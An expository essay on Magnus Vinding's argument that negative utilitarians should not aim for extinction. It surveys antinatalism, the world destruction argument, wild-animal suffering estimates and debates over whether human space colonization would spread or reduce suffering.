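# Magnus Vinding's "Anti-Natalism and the Future of Suffering" and his argument against aiming for extinction

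## The book and the objection it answers

*Anti-Natalism and the Future of Suffering* (2015) is a short essay by the Danish writer Magnus Vinding, with the subtitle *Why Negative Utilitarians Should Not Aim for Extinction*. Negative utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that leaves the least total suffering. Since the 1950s, critics have replied that anyone who believes this ought to welcome the end of the human race, or of all beings that can feel. Vinding gives priority to reducing suffering but rejects that conclusion.

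Vinding released the essay through Smashwords, a distributor of self-published ebooks, and reissued it in August 2024 with himself as publisher. His other books include several on veganism and the moral standing of animals, and *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), which defends the family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. This family includes negative utilitarianism. He and Tobias Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which researches how to do so effectively.

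### Two descriptions of one essay

The 2015 description begins, "This short essay argues against the anti-natalist position." The next sentence says that if humanity is to minimize suffering, "it must engage with the world, not opt out of it." The description of the 2024 edition keeps that sentence but replaces the first with one saying that the essay "questions whether advocating for anti-natalism is the best way to reduce suffering."

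The change in the blurb's wording is significant. Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong, or always a harm, to bring new people (on some versions, any sentient beings) into existence. Vinding would have to show that creating people is at least sometimes harmless or permissible to argue against that view. He could question the advocacy while agreeing with antinatalists about the ethics, because he would only need to show that campaigning against births is a poor use of an altruist's time. Vinding published the reissue himself, so the new wording is presumably his, but a new blurb doesn't show that he rewrote the essay.

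It does match what he had come to argue in the meantime. *Antinatalism and reducing suffering* (2021) borrows the idea of "suspicious convergence" from a 2016 piece by Lewis. In Lewis's example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When he hears that his friend cares about human welfare instead, he concludes that the opera is best for that too. Vinding thinks people who move straight from "reduce suffering" to "tell people not to have children" are reasoning like Oliver. There are so many ways to influence the future that it would be a remarkable coincidence if this simple one were the best. He also doubts that preventing a human birth reduces suffering at all, once the effects on wild animals are counted. Yet he expects many antinatalists to have a good influence by drawing attention to suffering, and he suggests that they make their case about wild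 animals in particular, which is odd advice from someone who thinks antinatalism is simply false.

The title and the two descriptions give the essay's thesis but not the steps of its argument. For each step below, this report names the work in which Vinding or someone else makes it.

### How each view seems to lead to extinction

From negative utilitarianism the route is short. A world with nobody in it contains no suffering, and any world with people or animals in it contains some. How firmly this commits a negative utilitarian depends on what she thinks about happiness. The philosopher Toby Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, separates four versions:

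- Absolute: only suffering counts.
- Lexical: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
- Lexical threshold: there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh.
- Weak: happiness can always outweigh suffering, but suffering counts for more.

On the absolute and lexical versions of negative utilitarianism, an empty world is better than one containing even a single pinprick. On the threshold version, the suffering has to be worse than that, but if the threshold is anywhere near torture, the actual world passes it every day. The weak version doesn't settle whether an empty world would be better. Suppose a weak negative utilitarian values the future at *H* − *kS*, where *H* is total happiness, *S* is total suffering and *k* is some number above 1. A painless end to everything scores zero, so it is better than continuing only if *H* is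 less than *kS*, and people who agree on *k* can still disagree about whether it is.

Antinatalists use a different argument. The best known is David Benatar, who taught moral philosophy at the University of Cape Town and wrote *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). In *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, an interview with the magazine *Farsight*, he compares existing with never existing. If a person comes into existence, the pains in their life are bad and the pleasures are good. If the person never exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. So never existing has an advantage over existing and no matching drawback. Benatar adds that lives contain more pain than pleasure and that people overrate their own lives, partly because they remember the good better than the bad and partly because they adapt to misfortune.

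If nobody should have children, some generation will be the last. Benatar accepts this, and says that a world without humans or other sentient beings would be "a much better world than the one that exists now." He wants people to phase humanity out voluntarily, and he rejects coercion. He also separates starting a life from continuing one. His argument does not justify killing, because a person who already exists has an interest in going on living. He expects the last generation to suffer badly, but does not think this justifies having more children, which he compares to running a Ponzi scheme. Matti Häyry, in *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024), likewise holds that anyone who opposes all births must be ready to justify eventual extinction.

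Antinatalism and negative utilitarianism overlap in their conclusion but are otherwise independent. One can be an antinatalist without caring about totals of suffering. Magnusson (2026) discusses one such argument in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, which holds that parents impose serious harm on a child who has not consented, and cannot justify this as sparing the child something worse. A negative utilitarian does not object to birth as such, and should want a child to exist if she will prevent more suffering than she undergoes and causes.

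An exchange about technology shows how far apart this puts Vinding and Benatar. *Farsight* asked Benatar whether a future implant that abolished pain would undo his conclusion. He answered with the example of anaesthesia, which dates from the nineteenth century. He thinks an ancient optimist who foresaw it could not have justified having children on the grounds that their distant descendants would benefit, when every generation until then would have teeth pulled and limbs cut off while fully awake. Vinding's call for humanity to stay and work on suffering puts him close to the optimist, and a negative utilitarian can side with the optimist if total suffering ends up lower. For Benatar, a lower total is not a justification, since each person in the chain still bears a harm that they could have escaped by never existing. The essay could therefore be right about every fact and still not persuade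 him, which is a reason to prefer the 2024 description to the 2015 one.

### The world destruction argument

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Karl Popper proposed that people should demand the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart (1958) named this principle and tried to refute it in *Negative Utilitarianism*, a two-page note in the journal *Mind*. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, later wrote in a chapter also called *Negative utilitarianism* that charitable readers should not take Popper for a negative utilitarian in this sense. R. N. Smart's objection is now called the world destruction argument, and Knutsson (2017) notes a Swedish forerunner from 1955.

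Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying of natural causes, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism implies that the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thinks using it would be wicked, and concludes that something is wrong with the principle. His argument needs only a very modest factual premise, that the people already alive have some suffering ahead of them. It doesn't rely on the suffering of later generations.

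Smart argues that, by the same reasoning, killing a single person painlessly benefits the victim. Grief and social disorder count against it, but he supposes that a state could manage these with a system of licences. The killing doesn't have to be entirely painless either, because the toothache and illness ahead of a man will usually outweigh the brief misery of a stabbing. An ordinary utilitarian can object that the dead would have had happy years, but a negative utilitarian who gives happiness no weight can't make that objection.

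Alongside his principle about suffering, Popper had proposed two others, which were to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. Smart saw that his "benevolent world-exploder" might violate both. He replied that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there is no long run after the explosion. This reply is the most important part of the note, because most of the practical reasons for not killing people concern what happens afterwards.

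Smart's argument is also inconsistent, because the weapon destroys the human race, yet by the end he calls the person who explodes it a saviour of the animals as well. Killing only humans does nothing for animals in the wild, and a negative utilitarian who opposes human extinction can begin their argument from that point.

Ord's later version of the argument does not require the weapon to be painless. He writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", since the suffering involved would be small next to that of everyday life. He also argues that, other things being equal, a negative utilitarian who thinks lives are bad on balance must count their own mother's death as a huge benefit, about as good as ridding the rest of her life of all suffering. Ord argues that grief does not cancel the benefit, because she would die later anyway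 and her family would grieve then. On this view, he says, the best healthcare system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives.

### Vinding's replies about killing

A negative utilitarian can answer the objection in theory, by showing that the view, properly stated, gives Smart's ruler no duty to use the weapon. Or she can concede the imaginary case but argue that in practice nobody has such a weapon, and that people who tried to get the same result by other means would make suffering worse. Vinding makes both kinds of argument in different places, and his practical arguments are stronger.

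*The harm of death* (2015), which he published on Utilitarianism.com in the same year as the book, gives a practical answer. According to an abstract of the essay, dying is rarely free of harm and often extremely painful, and murder seldom makes it less so. Failed attempts can leave the victim disabled or in worse pain than a long, bad life would have involved. People depend on one another and work together to reduce suffering, so killing them undermines that work. Murder also brings chaos and violence, and weakens respect for sentient beings. These points make a persuasive case against actual murder but have almost no force against Smart's weapon, because Smart stipulated a painless death for everyone at once, with no botched attempts and no survivors to mourn or riot.

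Ord's point about grief needs a different answer, which Vinding (2022) gives in *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. Ord weighs only the mother's own suffering against her family's grief, and leaves out what she does for others, which will often far outweigh the pain in her own life. This answer works for most mothers, but it makes the badness of a death depend on how useful the person was, and it would count in favour of the death of someone who causes more suffering than they prevent. For such cases, Vinding relies on the general harm of murder, which he thinks negative utilitarians should do far more to prevent. On healthcare, he says they would do better to copy Belgium and the Netherlands, which have wide access to pain relief and legal voluntary euthanasia, than any failed state.

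His theoretical replies change what counts as bad, or add duties. In the same critique he observes that, under a preference-based version of negative utilitarianism, killing someone who wants to live is bad in itself, even if she feels nothing. In *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* he allows that premature death may itself be an objective bad. Either change helps with the case of painlessly murdering one person, but it is much less clear that either helps with the case of the weapon. If humanity continues, billions of later people will also die before they want to, so a ruler who must minimize the total of such deaths would still prefer that everyone die now rather than let such deaths continue indefinitely.

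A duty not to kill, even when killing would reduce total suffering, would stop the ruler. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a review of *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding points out that the philosophers Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld combine a priority for suffering with such duties. This answers Smart, but a person who adopts it has left negative utilitarianism for a view with several basic principles, and the book's subtitle is about negative utilitarians.

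In the same comments, Vinding argues that the objection also applies to classical utilitarianism. If the world's happiness and suffering otherwise cancelled out exactly, he writes, a classical utilitarian would have to destroy the world to prevent the smallest additional pain. Worse, she would have to press a button that tortured every sentient being for decades and then destroyed the world, provided that enough pleasure arose in some new world afterwards. This reply is effective against Ord, who is sympathetic to utilitarianism and objects only to the extra weight on suffering. A critic who rejects every form of utilitarianism can accept the reply and still think the ruler's duty is absurd.

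The book belongs with the practical answers. Both descriptions take minimizing suffering as the goal and make a claim about how to reach it, and the subtitle concerns what negative utilitarians should *aim* for. Vinding can grant that an empty world would contain the least suffering possible, but he has to show that people who aim for one would do worse, by their own measure, than people who stay and work on the causes of suffering. This practical argument would give Smart's ruler no reason to hold back if his weapon ended all sentient life painlessly and permanently. If humans went extinct in any likelier way, the amount of suffering prevented would depend on which sentient beings survived.

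## Why human extinction would leave much suffering in place

If only humans disappeared, nearly every other animal on Earth would still be there. The practical case against aiming for human extinction starts from this fact and has four premises:

1. Nonhuman animals undergo most of the suffering on Earth, and they would go on suffering without humans.
2. Only humans might one day reduce that suffering on purpose.
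3. If sentient or technological life disappeared, it could evolve again.
4. Voluntary antinatalism cannot end a population, because the people who reject it keep having children.

Therefore, people who want to minimize suffering should not aim for human extinction.

The claim that humans might deliberately reduce wild animal suffering is the one most clearly tied to Vinding's book, because Knutsson (2019) cites the book for it. The rest of the argument comes from Vinding's later essays and from other writers. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that a surviving humanity would not add more suffering than it removed, for instance by colonizing space.

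### Animals in the wild

Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, imagines the last people watching their final sunsets on a planet they have returned "as close as possible to the Garden of Eden." Brian Tomasik quotes this in an essay for antinatalists on his website, Reducing Suffering, and objects that animals would still starve and eat one another. He thinks this would probably happen more than it does now, because there would be more animals. It could continue for up to 800 million years, his upper limit for how long multicellular life has left on Earth.

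Wild animals greatly outnumber the animals that people keep. Tomasik has estimated that there are 24 billion livestock worldwide, and he conservatively counts at least 60 billion wild land birds, 100 billion wild land mammals and 10 trillion wild fish. That is more than 400 wild animals for every farm animal, not counting insects.

It is harder to say how much these animals suffer. Sebo (2021), in *Wild Animal Ethics*, points out that many species have hundreds or thousands of young and leave them to fend for themselves, so the vast majority of wild animals die within days of birth. He thinks it "far from clear" that wild animals have lives worth living. Raal (2022), in *Better Never to Have Been in the Wild*, adds that wild animals face parasites, disease, extreme weather and violence within species, and cites evidence that they are more stressed than captive animals outside factory farms.

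Whether wild animals' lives are worth living matters to a weak negative utilitarian but not to an absolute one. Both need to consider how much the animals that die youngest can feel, because these animals account for most of the deaths. A fish larva that dies on its second day may feel a good deal or nothing at all. If it feels nothing, there is far less suffering than the number of deaths suggests.

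Human extinction would also end some suffering, including people's own and all that they inflict on farm animals. According to Raal, about 25 billion chickens are alive at any moment, most of them on factory farms. Knutsson reports that two specialists, F. Bailey Norwood and Sara Shields, rated the lives of US farm animals from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, which Norwood rated 3 and Shields −8. Someone who thinks that only birds and mammals suffer much could reasonably doubt that nature is worse than farming. The claim that *most* suffering happens in the wild therefore relies heavily on fish and insects, though the claim that wild animals would go on suffering without humans doesn't.

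### Tomasik's insect estimate

Tomasik also argues that humans already reduce the number of wild animals by taking over their habitats, perhaps by 10 percent or more worldwide. He estimates that a typical person prevents about 1.4 × 10⁷ insect-years of suffering per year, where an insect-year is one insect living for one year. From this he works out the effect of a single American birth:

1.4 × 10⁷ insect-years per year × 10 deaths per insect-year × 79 years ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰

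Over a lifetime, then, one American would prevent about 11 billion insects from living and dying.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. Tomasik applies a figure for the typical human to an American, which he thinks is cautious because people in rich countries probably prevent more. But an extra person may displace less habitat than the typical person does, especially if she grows up in an existing city. The figure of ten deaths per insect-year is a rough guess, counted in "adult-equivalent" insects, and he assumes these deaths are painful. The estimate also assumes that insects can suffer.

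Tomasik says the result would matter even if an insect had several orders of magnitude less moral weight than a human. If each insect had a millionth of a human's moral weight, 11 billion insects would count for as much as 11,000 people, and at a billionth they would count for as much as 11. They would count for nothing only if insects had no moral weight.

His calculation also leaves out the animals the extra person eats. Elsewhere in the essay he says that a typical American eats at least 25 land animals a year, or about 2,000 over 79 years, and many times more aquatic animals. Dividing 11 billion insects by 2,000 land animals gives 5.5 million insects per land animal. So anyone who thinks a typical farm animal suffers more than 5.5 million insects do should conclude that the extra American increases suffering, even before counting aquatic animals.

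Tomasik acknowledges "enormous uncertainty" in the numbers. He concludes only that persuading people to have fewer children plausibly increases suffering, and says the effect of having children on all future suffering is extremely difficult to calculate. He also does not expect humanity to keep reducing the number of wild animals if it spreads into space.

Vinding uses Tomasik's argument to criticize Benatar for counting the suffering of animals that lose their habitat to humans but not the suffering of the animals that would otherwise have been born there. The criticism is fair whatever the true total is, since a proper count has to include both.

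Tomasik's claim differs from the one for which Knutsson cites Vinding's book. Tomasik describes a side effect that people have now, mostly without meaning to, while Vinding's claim is about help that people may choose to give later. Either claim could be true without the other. If Tomasik were wrong about insects, humans might still learn to help wild animals, and if humans never cared about wild animals, their cities would still take up land where those animals could live. The two effects could even conflict, because people who cared about wild animals but had an overly optimistic view of nature would restore habitats and so increase the number of animals again.

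### Whether humans would help

Vinding argues for helping wild animals in his essay *The Speciesism of Leaving Nature Alone* (2016). In the essay's published description, he starts from the claim that discriminating by species is no more justified than discriminating by race or gender. He thinks it follows "quite directly" that refusing to help animals in nature is indefensible. If people would help a starving child, they need a reason other than species for leaving a starving fox alone.

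The essay's full title also refers to a theoretical case for "wildlife anti-natalism." Raal, who names Vinding as an inspiration, explains that this view extends Benatar's asymmetry between pleasure and pain to wild animals, which suggests that it may be best for them never to exist. Raal defends a weaker version that covers most wild animals but not all.

Vinding argued against antinatalism in 2015 and in favor of a version of it for wildlife a year later, but the two positions are consistent. Wild animals such as salmon can't decide not to reproduce, as a person who reads Benatar can. Antinatalism for wildlife therefore needs somebody else to act on it, and human extinction would leave nobody to do so.

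The case against extinction depends on some chance that humans will help, and the argument about speciesism shows at most that they ought to. Animal Ethics' *Introduction to Wild Animal Suffering* concedes that people often can't help, or would do more harm to other animals by trying, but maintains that they can do good overall in other cases. Proposals range from rescuing injured animals to rewriting the genomes of vertebrates, which the philosopher David Pearce favours. One optimist whom Tomasik quotes imagines a future civilization using a tiny fraction of its resources to send invisible drones to care for nearly every animal on Earth as it dies.

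In *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher*, Häyry considers Pearce's view that humans have a duty to live on and reduce misery, but thinks the chances that they will do so are "scanty." Present attitudes support him, since most people who care about wildlife want more of it.

Even a small chance that humans will reduce wild-animal suffering could be enough for their survival to lead to less expected suffering than their extinction. Suppose that without humans, wild animals would undergo a total amount of suffering *W* over the rest of Earth's habitable life. Humanity has a probability *p* of eventually reducing that total by a fraction *f*, and by surviving it adds an amount *A* of other suffering. Survival then leads to less expected suffering if *pfW* is greater than *A*. With a 1 percent chance of halving *W*, for example, *A* would have to be less than half a percent of *W*. Since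 *W* covers hundreds of millions of years, a few more centuries of human misery and factory farming might well add less than that, though suffering that humans spread to other planets might add more.

### Whether life would return

Knutsson credits H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins (1963) and J. J. C. Smart (1989) with the point that beings that suffer could evolve again even if all sentient life on Earth died out. If only humans died out, other sentient life would remain, and another technological species could evolve.

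It is uncertain whether a successor species would have time to evolve, and Knutsson suggests that Earth might become uninhabitable first. By Tomasik's dates, multicellular life may have arisen about 800 million years ago and has at most another 800 million years left. That seems like enough time for such a species to evolve from surviving mammals or birds, but probably not from microbes, which took far longer than that to give rise to animals the first time.

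A successor species might reduce wild-animal suffering too, which weakens the claim that only humans could. It might also be crueller than humans. In *Suffering, Infinity, and Universe Anti-Natalism*, an essay on how to act if infinite amounts of value are at stake, Vinding writes that a civilization descended from humanity could be better than one that emerged in its place, in which case negative utilitarians might do best to preserve humanity. But he thinks the opposite could just as well be true, and recommends more research. This is a weak reason to be cautious about extinction, since it depends on comparing humanity with a species nobody knows anything about.

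Someone who wants all sentient life to end can admit that it might return. If the chance of that is one in three, there is still a two-in-three chance that suffering on Earth ends for good. Even a gap of 100 million years would be an enormous gain for a negative utilitarian.

### Why voluntary antinatalism would fail

Tomasik thinks the voluntary phase-out Benatar wants cannot work. He writes that even if antinatalists convinced 99 percent of people, the other 1 percent would keep reproducing and pass on their genes and worldview.

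A simple model shows how many people would have to accept antinatalism for the population to shrink. Let *c* be the share of people who accept antinatalism and have no children, and let *n* be the average number of children per couple among everyone else. Each generation is then (1 − *c*)*n*/2 times the size of the one before. If *n* is 3, the population shrinks only while more than a third of people accept antinatalism. Suppose 99 percent accept it in one generation and nobody does after that. The remaining 1 percent then grows by half each generation and reaches the original population size within twelve generations.

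A psychologist makes a similar argument in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post by Häyry and Sukenick. The commenter thinks this kind of selection has largely happened already, which is why antinatalism strikes most people as ridiculous. Antinatalists could succeed only if every family line ended at roughly the same time. Otherwise, everyone born later would descend from the lines that continued, and would resist antinatalism even more strongly.

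Both arguments assume that children tend to share their parents' attitude to having children. Children often don't, so persuasion could in principle keep *c* high for many generations. But it is very hard to believe that persuasion could cause extinction, because it would have to work in every community, including those with the largest families and the strongest opposition to antinatalism, and keep working until nobody was left.

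If campaigning can only make the population somewhat smaller, antinatalists who care about total suffering should judge it by the effects of somewhat fewer births. Tomasik's insect estimate is relevant to them because it concerns individual births. He suggests that antinatalists might reduce suffering by having children, who would probably care about suffering more than most people do, although he thinks very active campaigners should probably put their time and money into the cause instead. An antinatalist who objects to birth as such can ignore these arguments, because she thinks sparing a few children is worthwhile even if humanity never dies out.

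### Ending all sentient life as the goal

An extinctionist can accept most of this and reply that if animals undergo most of the suffering, the goal should be to end all sentient life, not only human life.

Häyry's classification in *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* shows which antinatalists can say this. He first separates those who reject extinction from those who accept it. People who reject it might allow births only in good conditions, or hope to extend existing lives indefinitely, or want humanity to continue in some virtual form. Those who accept extinction disagree about whose, depending on what they value:

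- **Anthropocentric** antinatalists care about human dignity or human welfare, and accept the extinction of humans.
- **Biocentric** antinatalists value all life, and want humans to shrink in number or step aside for the sake of other species.
- **Sentiocentric** antinatalists care only about preventing and relieving suffering, which leads them to the end of all sentient life.

Wild-animal suffering is a problem only for the sentiocentric view. A biocentric antinatalist is glad to leave behind a planet full of wild animals. Julio Cabrera, one of Häyry's anthropocentric examples, argues that parents treat their children as mere means, which would be wrong whatever happened to animals afterwards. Negative utilitarians belong with the sentiocentric antinatalists. *The Philosophy to End All Philosophy* (2024), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes the sentiocentrists'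 best possible world as one in which "the cycle of sentience, be that organic or otherwise, is broken." Häyry observes that this may not be enough for a pure negative utilitarian, who would have reason to want all life and even all Earth-like planets gone, because sentience could emerge again.

The fact that wild animals would outlive humanity doesn't count against the wider goal of ending all sentient life, and is the extinctionist's reason for adopting it. But the claim that only humans can act on purpose still holds, and it counts against human extinction. Wild animals won't stop reproducing because of an argument, so anyone who wants all sentient life to end needs humans to be around until it does. An extinctionist who urges people to have no children is therefore asking the only species that could share this goal to die out before it is achieved.

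The possibility that life would return also remains a problem, since nobody would be there to notice. Voluntary antinatalism is even less useful for this goal than for human extinction, because animals can't volunteer. Extinction would have to be imposed on beings that are trying to stay alive. Benatar rejects coercion, and Häyry does not advocate involuntary extinction for humans or for wild animals, whose drive to survive he says is beyond his comprehension. He would be pleased to see humans and farm animals stop reproducing, so his position would leave wild-animal suffering in place. He can accept that because, unlike a negative utilitarian, he isn't trying to minimize total suffering.

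An extinctionist could keep the end of all sentient life as an ideal without any plan for reaching it, but the ideal would then give her very little practical guidance. Knutsson notes that negative utilitarians have strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who have other goals, partly because compromise improves their chances of getting what matters most to them. Tomasik likewise advises antinatalists to stop pushing for the elimination of humanity in a world full of people who love life, and to work on goals they can achieve. His examples are research into humane slaughter for fish, opposition to habitat conservation, and spreading concern about extreme suffering. Opposing conservation follows from his view that fewer wild animals means less suffering, though many animal lovers will find it perverse.

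## Whether a surviving humanity would reduce suffering or spread it

If humanity died out, animals would go on suffering on Earth for hundreds of millions of years. If it survives, it may learn to help them, but it may also settle other planets and spread suffering to them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that nearly all expected future beings live in scenarios where humans or their successors colonize space. So even an unlikely expansion could matter more than everything that happens on Earth. Vinding wants humanity to engage with the world to minimize suffering, and doing so could turn out very well or very badly.

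### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published online in 1995, David Pearce proposes that humans use genetic engineering and other biotechnology to abolish suffering in themselves and eventually in all sentient life. One objection is that pain is useful, since animals that can't feel it don't notice their injuries. Pearce replies that a warning has to feel worse than what came before it but doesn't have to feel bad. An animal whose experience ranged from pleasant to blissful could still learn to avoid fire, because going near it would make the animal less happy.

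Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Pearce, who thinks it naive to suppose that a negative utilitarian would welcome human extinction, because only humans or their "potential superintelligent successors" could phase out the cruelties of nature. He also hopes they will take on "stewardship of our entire Hubble volume", a region billions of light years across. If animals are starving on other planets, humans might one day rescue them too.

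Pearce's argument is about what humans can do, but people who can redesign animals or cross interstellar space can also use those abilities to spread suffering. His claim that only humans or their successors could help is more secure, though a critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that AI systems that cannot suffer might look after wild animals without humans. Humans would have to build those systems first, so a negative utilitarian who likes the idea still has a reason to want humanity to last until then.

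### Weighing relief against added suffering

Once space is taken into account, the comparison between survival and extinction needs another term. Let *R* be the expected suffering that a surviving humanity would relieve, *P* the suffering it would prevent other civilizations from causing, and *A* the suffering it would add. Survival lowers expected suffering only if

*R* + *P* > *A*

*R* covers wild animals on Earth and any beings humans rescue elsewhere. *P* matters because another civilization might settle space if humans did not. *A* now includes the suffering of any beings humans create in space.

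Here is an example with invented numbers. Call the suffering that wild animals would undergo on Earth after human extinction 100 units. Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of halving it, so that *R* is 5. Suppose also that *P* is 2, and that humans add 1 unit if they stay on Earth. Survival then looks clearly better, by 7 to 1. Now add a 1-in-10,000 chance that humans reproduce Earth's wild-animal suffering on a million other planets:

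0.0001 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10,000

*A* is now 10,001, and survival looks far worse than extinction. Someone could be 99.99 percent sure that this expansion will never happen and still get that result. Survival would look better than extinction only if the chance of expansion were below 6 in 100 million.

The same arithmetic can favour survival. If a million planets already have as much suffering as Earth, and humans have a 1-in-5,000 chance of ending that suffering, *R* rises by 20,000 and survival is better again. The answer then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either.

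### Tomasik's case against colonization

Tomasik thinks the suffering humanity could spread through space outweighs the suffering it could prevent on Earth. In his essay for antinatalists on the website Reducing Suffering, he compares the suffering of wild animals on Earth over the next 800 million years with the suffering of minds on billions of planets over trillions of years. If each planet held as much suffering as Earth, the total for just one billion planets over one trillion years would be more than a trillion times larger.

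Humans may reduce the number of wild animals on Earth, but most of the galaxy is empty as far as anyone knows, so settlers there would have few animals to displace and many opportunities to add more. Tomasik also thinks a larger human population might develop the technology for colonization sooner, which he considers bad. But he thinks the timing matters much less than how humane the colonizing society is.

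Tomasik expects new suffering to come from terraforming (making another planet habitable), from seeding planets with life, and from computer simulations detailed enough to contain sentient beings. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Wild animal welfare in the far future* doubts that people will terraform much, because it is much harder than building O'Neill cylinders (huge rotating space habitats). This is a good reason to expect fewer wild vertebrates in space, but it doesn't apply to simulations. It is also uncertain whether a simulated animal would feel anything.

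The Forum critic supposes a one-in-a-million chance that humans spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earth-sized planets. The expected addition is one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering. Humans cannot relieve more than that on Earth, so even complete success there would only cancel out the addition. A million planets is also few compared with the roughly ten trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way. The probability is a guess, but a much lower one is hard to defend when several scientists already want to use the technology.

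### Seeding other planets with life

Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, points out that some people regard spreading life as a moral imperative. One example he discusses on Reducing Suffering is Michael Mautner, whose "panbiotic ethics" aims to maximize the amount of life in the galaxy. Mautner's followers could start before there are any human settlements in space, by sending microbes to lifeless planets on uncrewed probes (directed panspermia). These probes would be relatively cheap because nobody would have to survive the journey.

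In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, O'Brien (2022) argues against missions to seed other planets with life. The distances and timescales are so great that humans would almost certainly never see the results, so the missions need some justification other than human wellbeing. If sentient animals did evolve, he expects them to suffer as animals on Earth do, because natural selection itself causes that suffering. He also argues that, whatever the total balance of happiness and suffering, people who create sentient beings have duties to them, and nobody could fulfil those duties to animals that evolve on a distant planet long after the probe arrives.

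*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a 2025 manuscript, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. It argues that "more pleasure than suffering" is too low a standard for creating a biosphere, especially as the decision would be almost impossible to reverse, while people who hold off can still change their minds. It also argues that probably no one could show that the standard had been met, since people disagree about how much pleasure makes up for being eaten alive, or whether any amount does.

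The same manuscript answers an objection that resembles the world destruction argument. The objection is that if wild animals' lives are bad enough that humans should not create more of them, humans should also exterminate the ones on Earth. The author replies that people can condemn conceiving a child in order to abandon it without wanting to kill orphans. This is a good reply for anyone who thinks killing is worse than declining to create. A strict negative utilitarian can't use it because she cares only about how much suffering results. She would have to argue that extermination has bad effects.

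O'Brien and the manuscript give strong reasons not to seed other planets with life. Those reasons alone don't show that humans should die out, because humans could survive without seeding planets.

### Visser's ban on settling space

An antinatalist who does want humanity to die out might also settle for keeping it on Earth. In his master's thesis at the University of the Witwatersrand, *Keeping Our Eggs in Earth's Basket*, Visser (2018) defends "planetary confinement". He accepts four arguments for antinatalism, three of them from or based on Benatar's work, and concludes that extinction would be good if it happened because people stopped having children. Space colonization would delay extinction, perhaps beyond the death of the Sun. Settlers in scattered, independent colonies would be very hard to wipe out, since a disaster in one would leave the others unharmed. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking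 have recommended colonization for this reason, as life insurance for the species.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in colonizing the Virgo Supercluster prevents between 10¹³ and 10²⁹ potential human lives. Bostrom counted this as a loss, but Visser sees it as an enormous amount of harm avoided.

Visser would ban space colonization but leave procreation legal. To enforce a ban on having children, a state would have to monitor pregnancies and force women to have abortions, which he thinks would violate their autonomy and cause great harm. A ban on settling space would not affect most people, because they would never leave Earth anyway. He would write the ban into international space law, whose main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

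Like Benatar, Visser does not accept the last generation's suffering as a reason to put off extinction. He argues that, barring a sudden catastrophe, some last generation will suffer whenever extinction comes, so delay only adds the suffering of everyone born in between. A negative utilitarian would want to check whether the last generation would be equally large and badly off at any date, but the argument is otherwise sound.

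Visser's ban is the most practical proposal in this debate, though he is too optimistic about enforcing it. The ban would have to last for as long as anyone had the technology to leave, and a single country or company could defeat it. It would also rule out Pearce's rescue missions if they required permanent settlements. For a negative utilitarian who agrees with Tomasik, the ban is probably still worthwhile. Visser supports extinction, but someone who rejects it can support his ban for the sake of the animals that settlers might bring with them.

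### The case that survival reduces suffering

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that reducing the risk of extinction has positive expected value on many moral views. They do not base this view on present trends. In their model of a future that resembles the present, colonization is good if each being's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

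Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on what future people will want. Future people might share our considered values or care about quite different things, but it would be strange if they valued exactly what we think is bad. They would therefore put more resources into creating happy beings than miserable ones. This argument won't persuade absolute negative utilitarians, who give happy beings no weight, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that colonizing an otherwise empty universe looks bad on strongly suffering-focused views. But they also offer arguments meant to appeal even to people who hold those views.

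One of these concerns *P*, the suffering that humans would prevent others from causing. If humanity dies out, another species from Earth or aliens might colonize space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such colonizers to be worse by our standards, since their values would probably be further from ours. Let *p* be the probability that others colonize space if humans do not, and let *x* be the suffering they would cause as a multiple of what human colonizers would cause. Other things aside, human survival leads to less suffering only if *px* is greater than 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that *p* is about 30 percent, so the others would have to cause more than 3.3 times as much suffering as human colonizers.

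Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own model makes it hard for *x* to exceed 3.3. It assumes that other colonizers would create no more good and bad in total than humans would. Even in the worst case, where everything the others created was bad, *x* would be only 2 if human colonization contained equal amounts of good and bad. To get *x* above 3.3, human colonization would have to contain at least 2.3 times as much good as bad, and the others would have to be close to the worst case. So this argument should make a pessimist about human colonization less keen on extinction, which is all that Brauner and Grosse-Holz claim for it, but on their numbers it can't make her favour survival.

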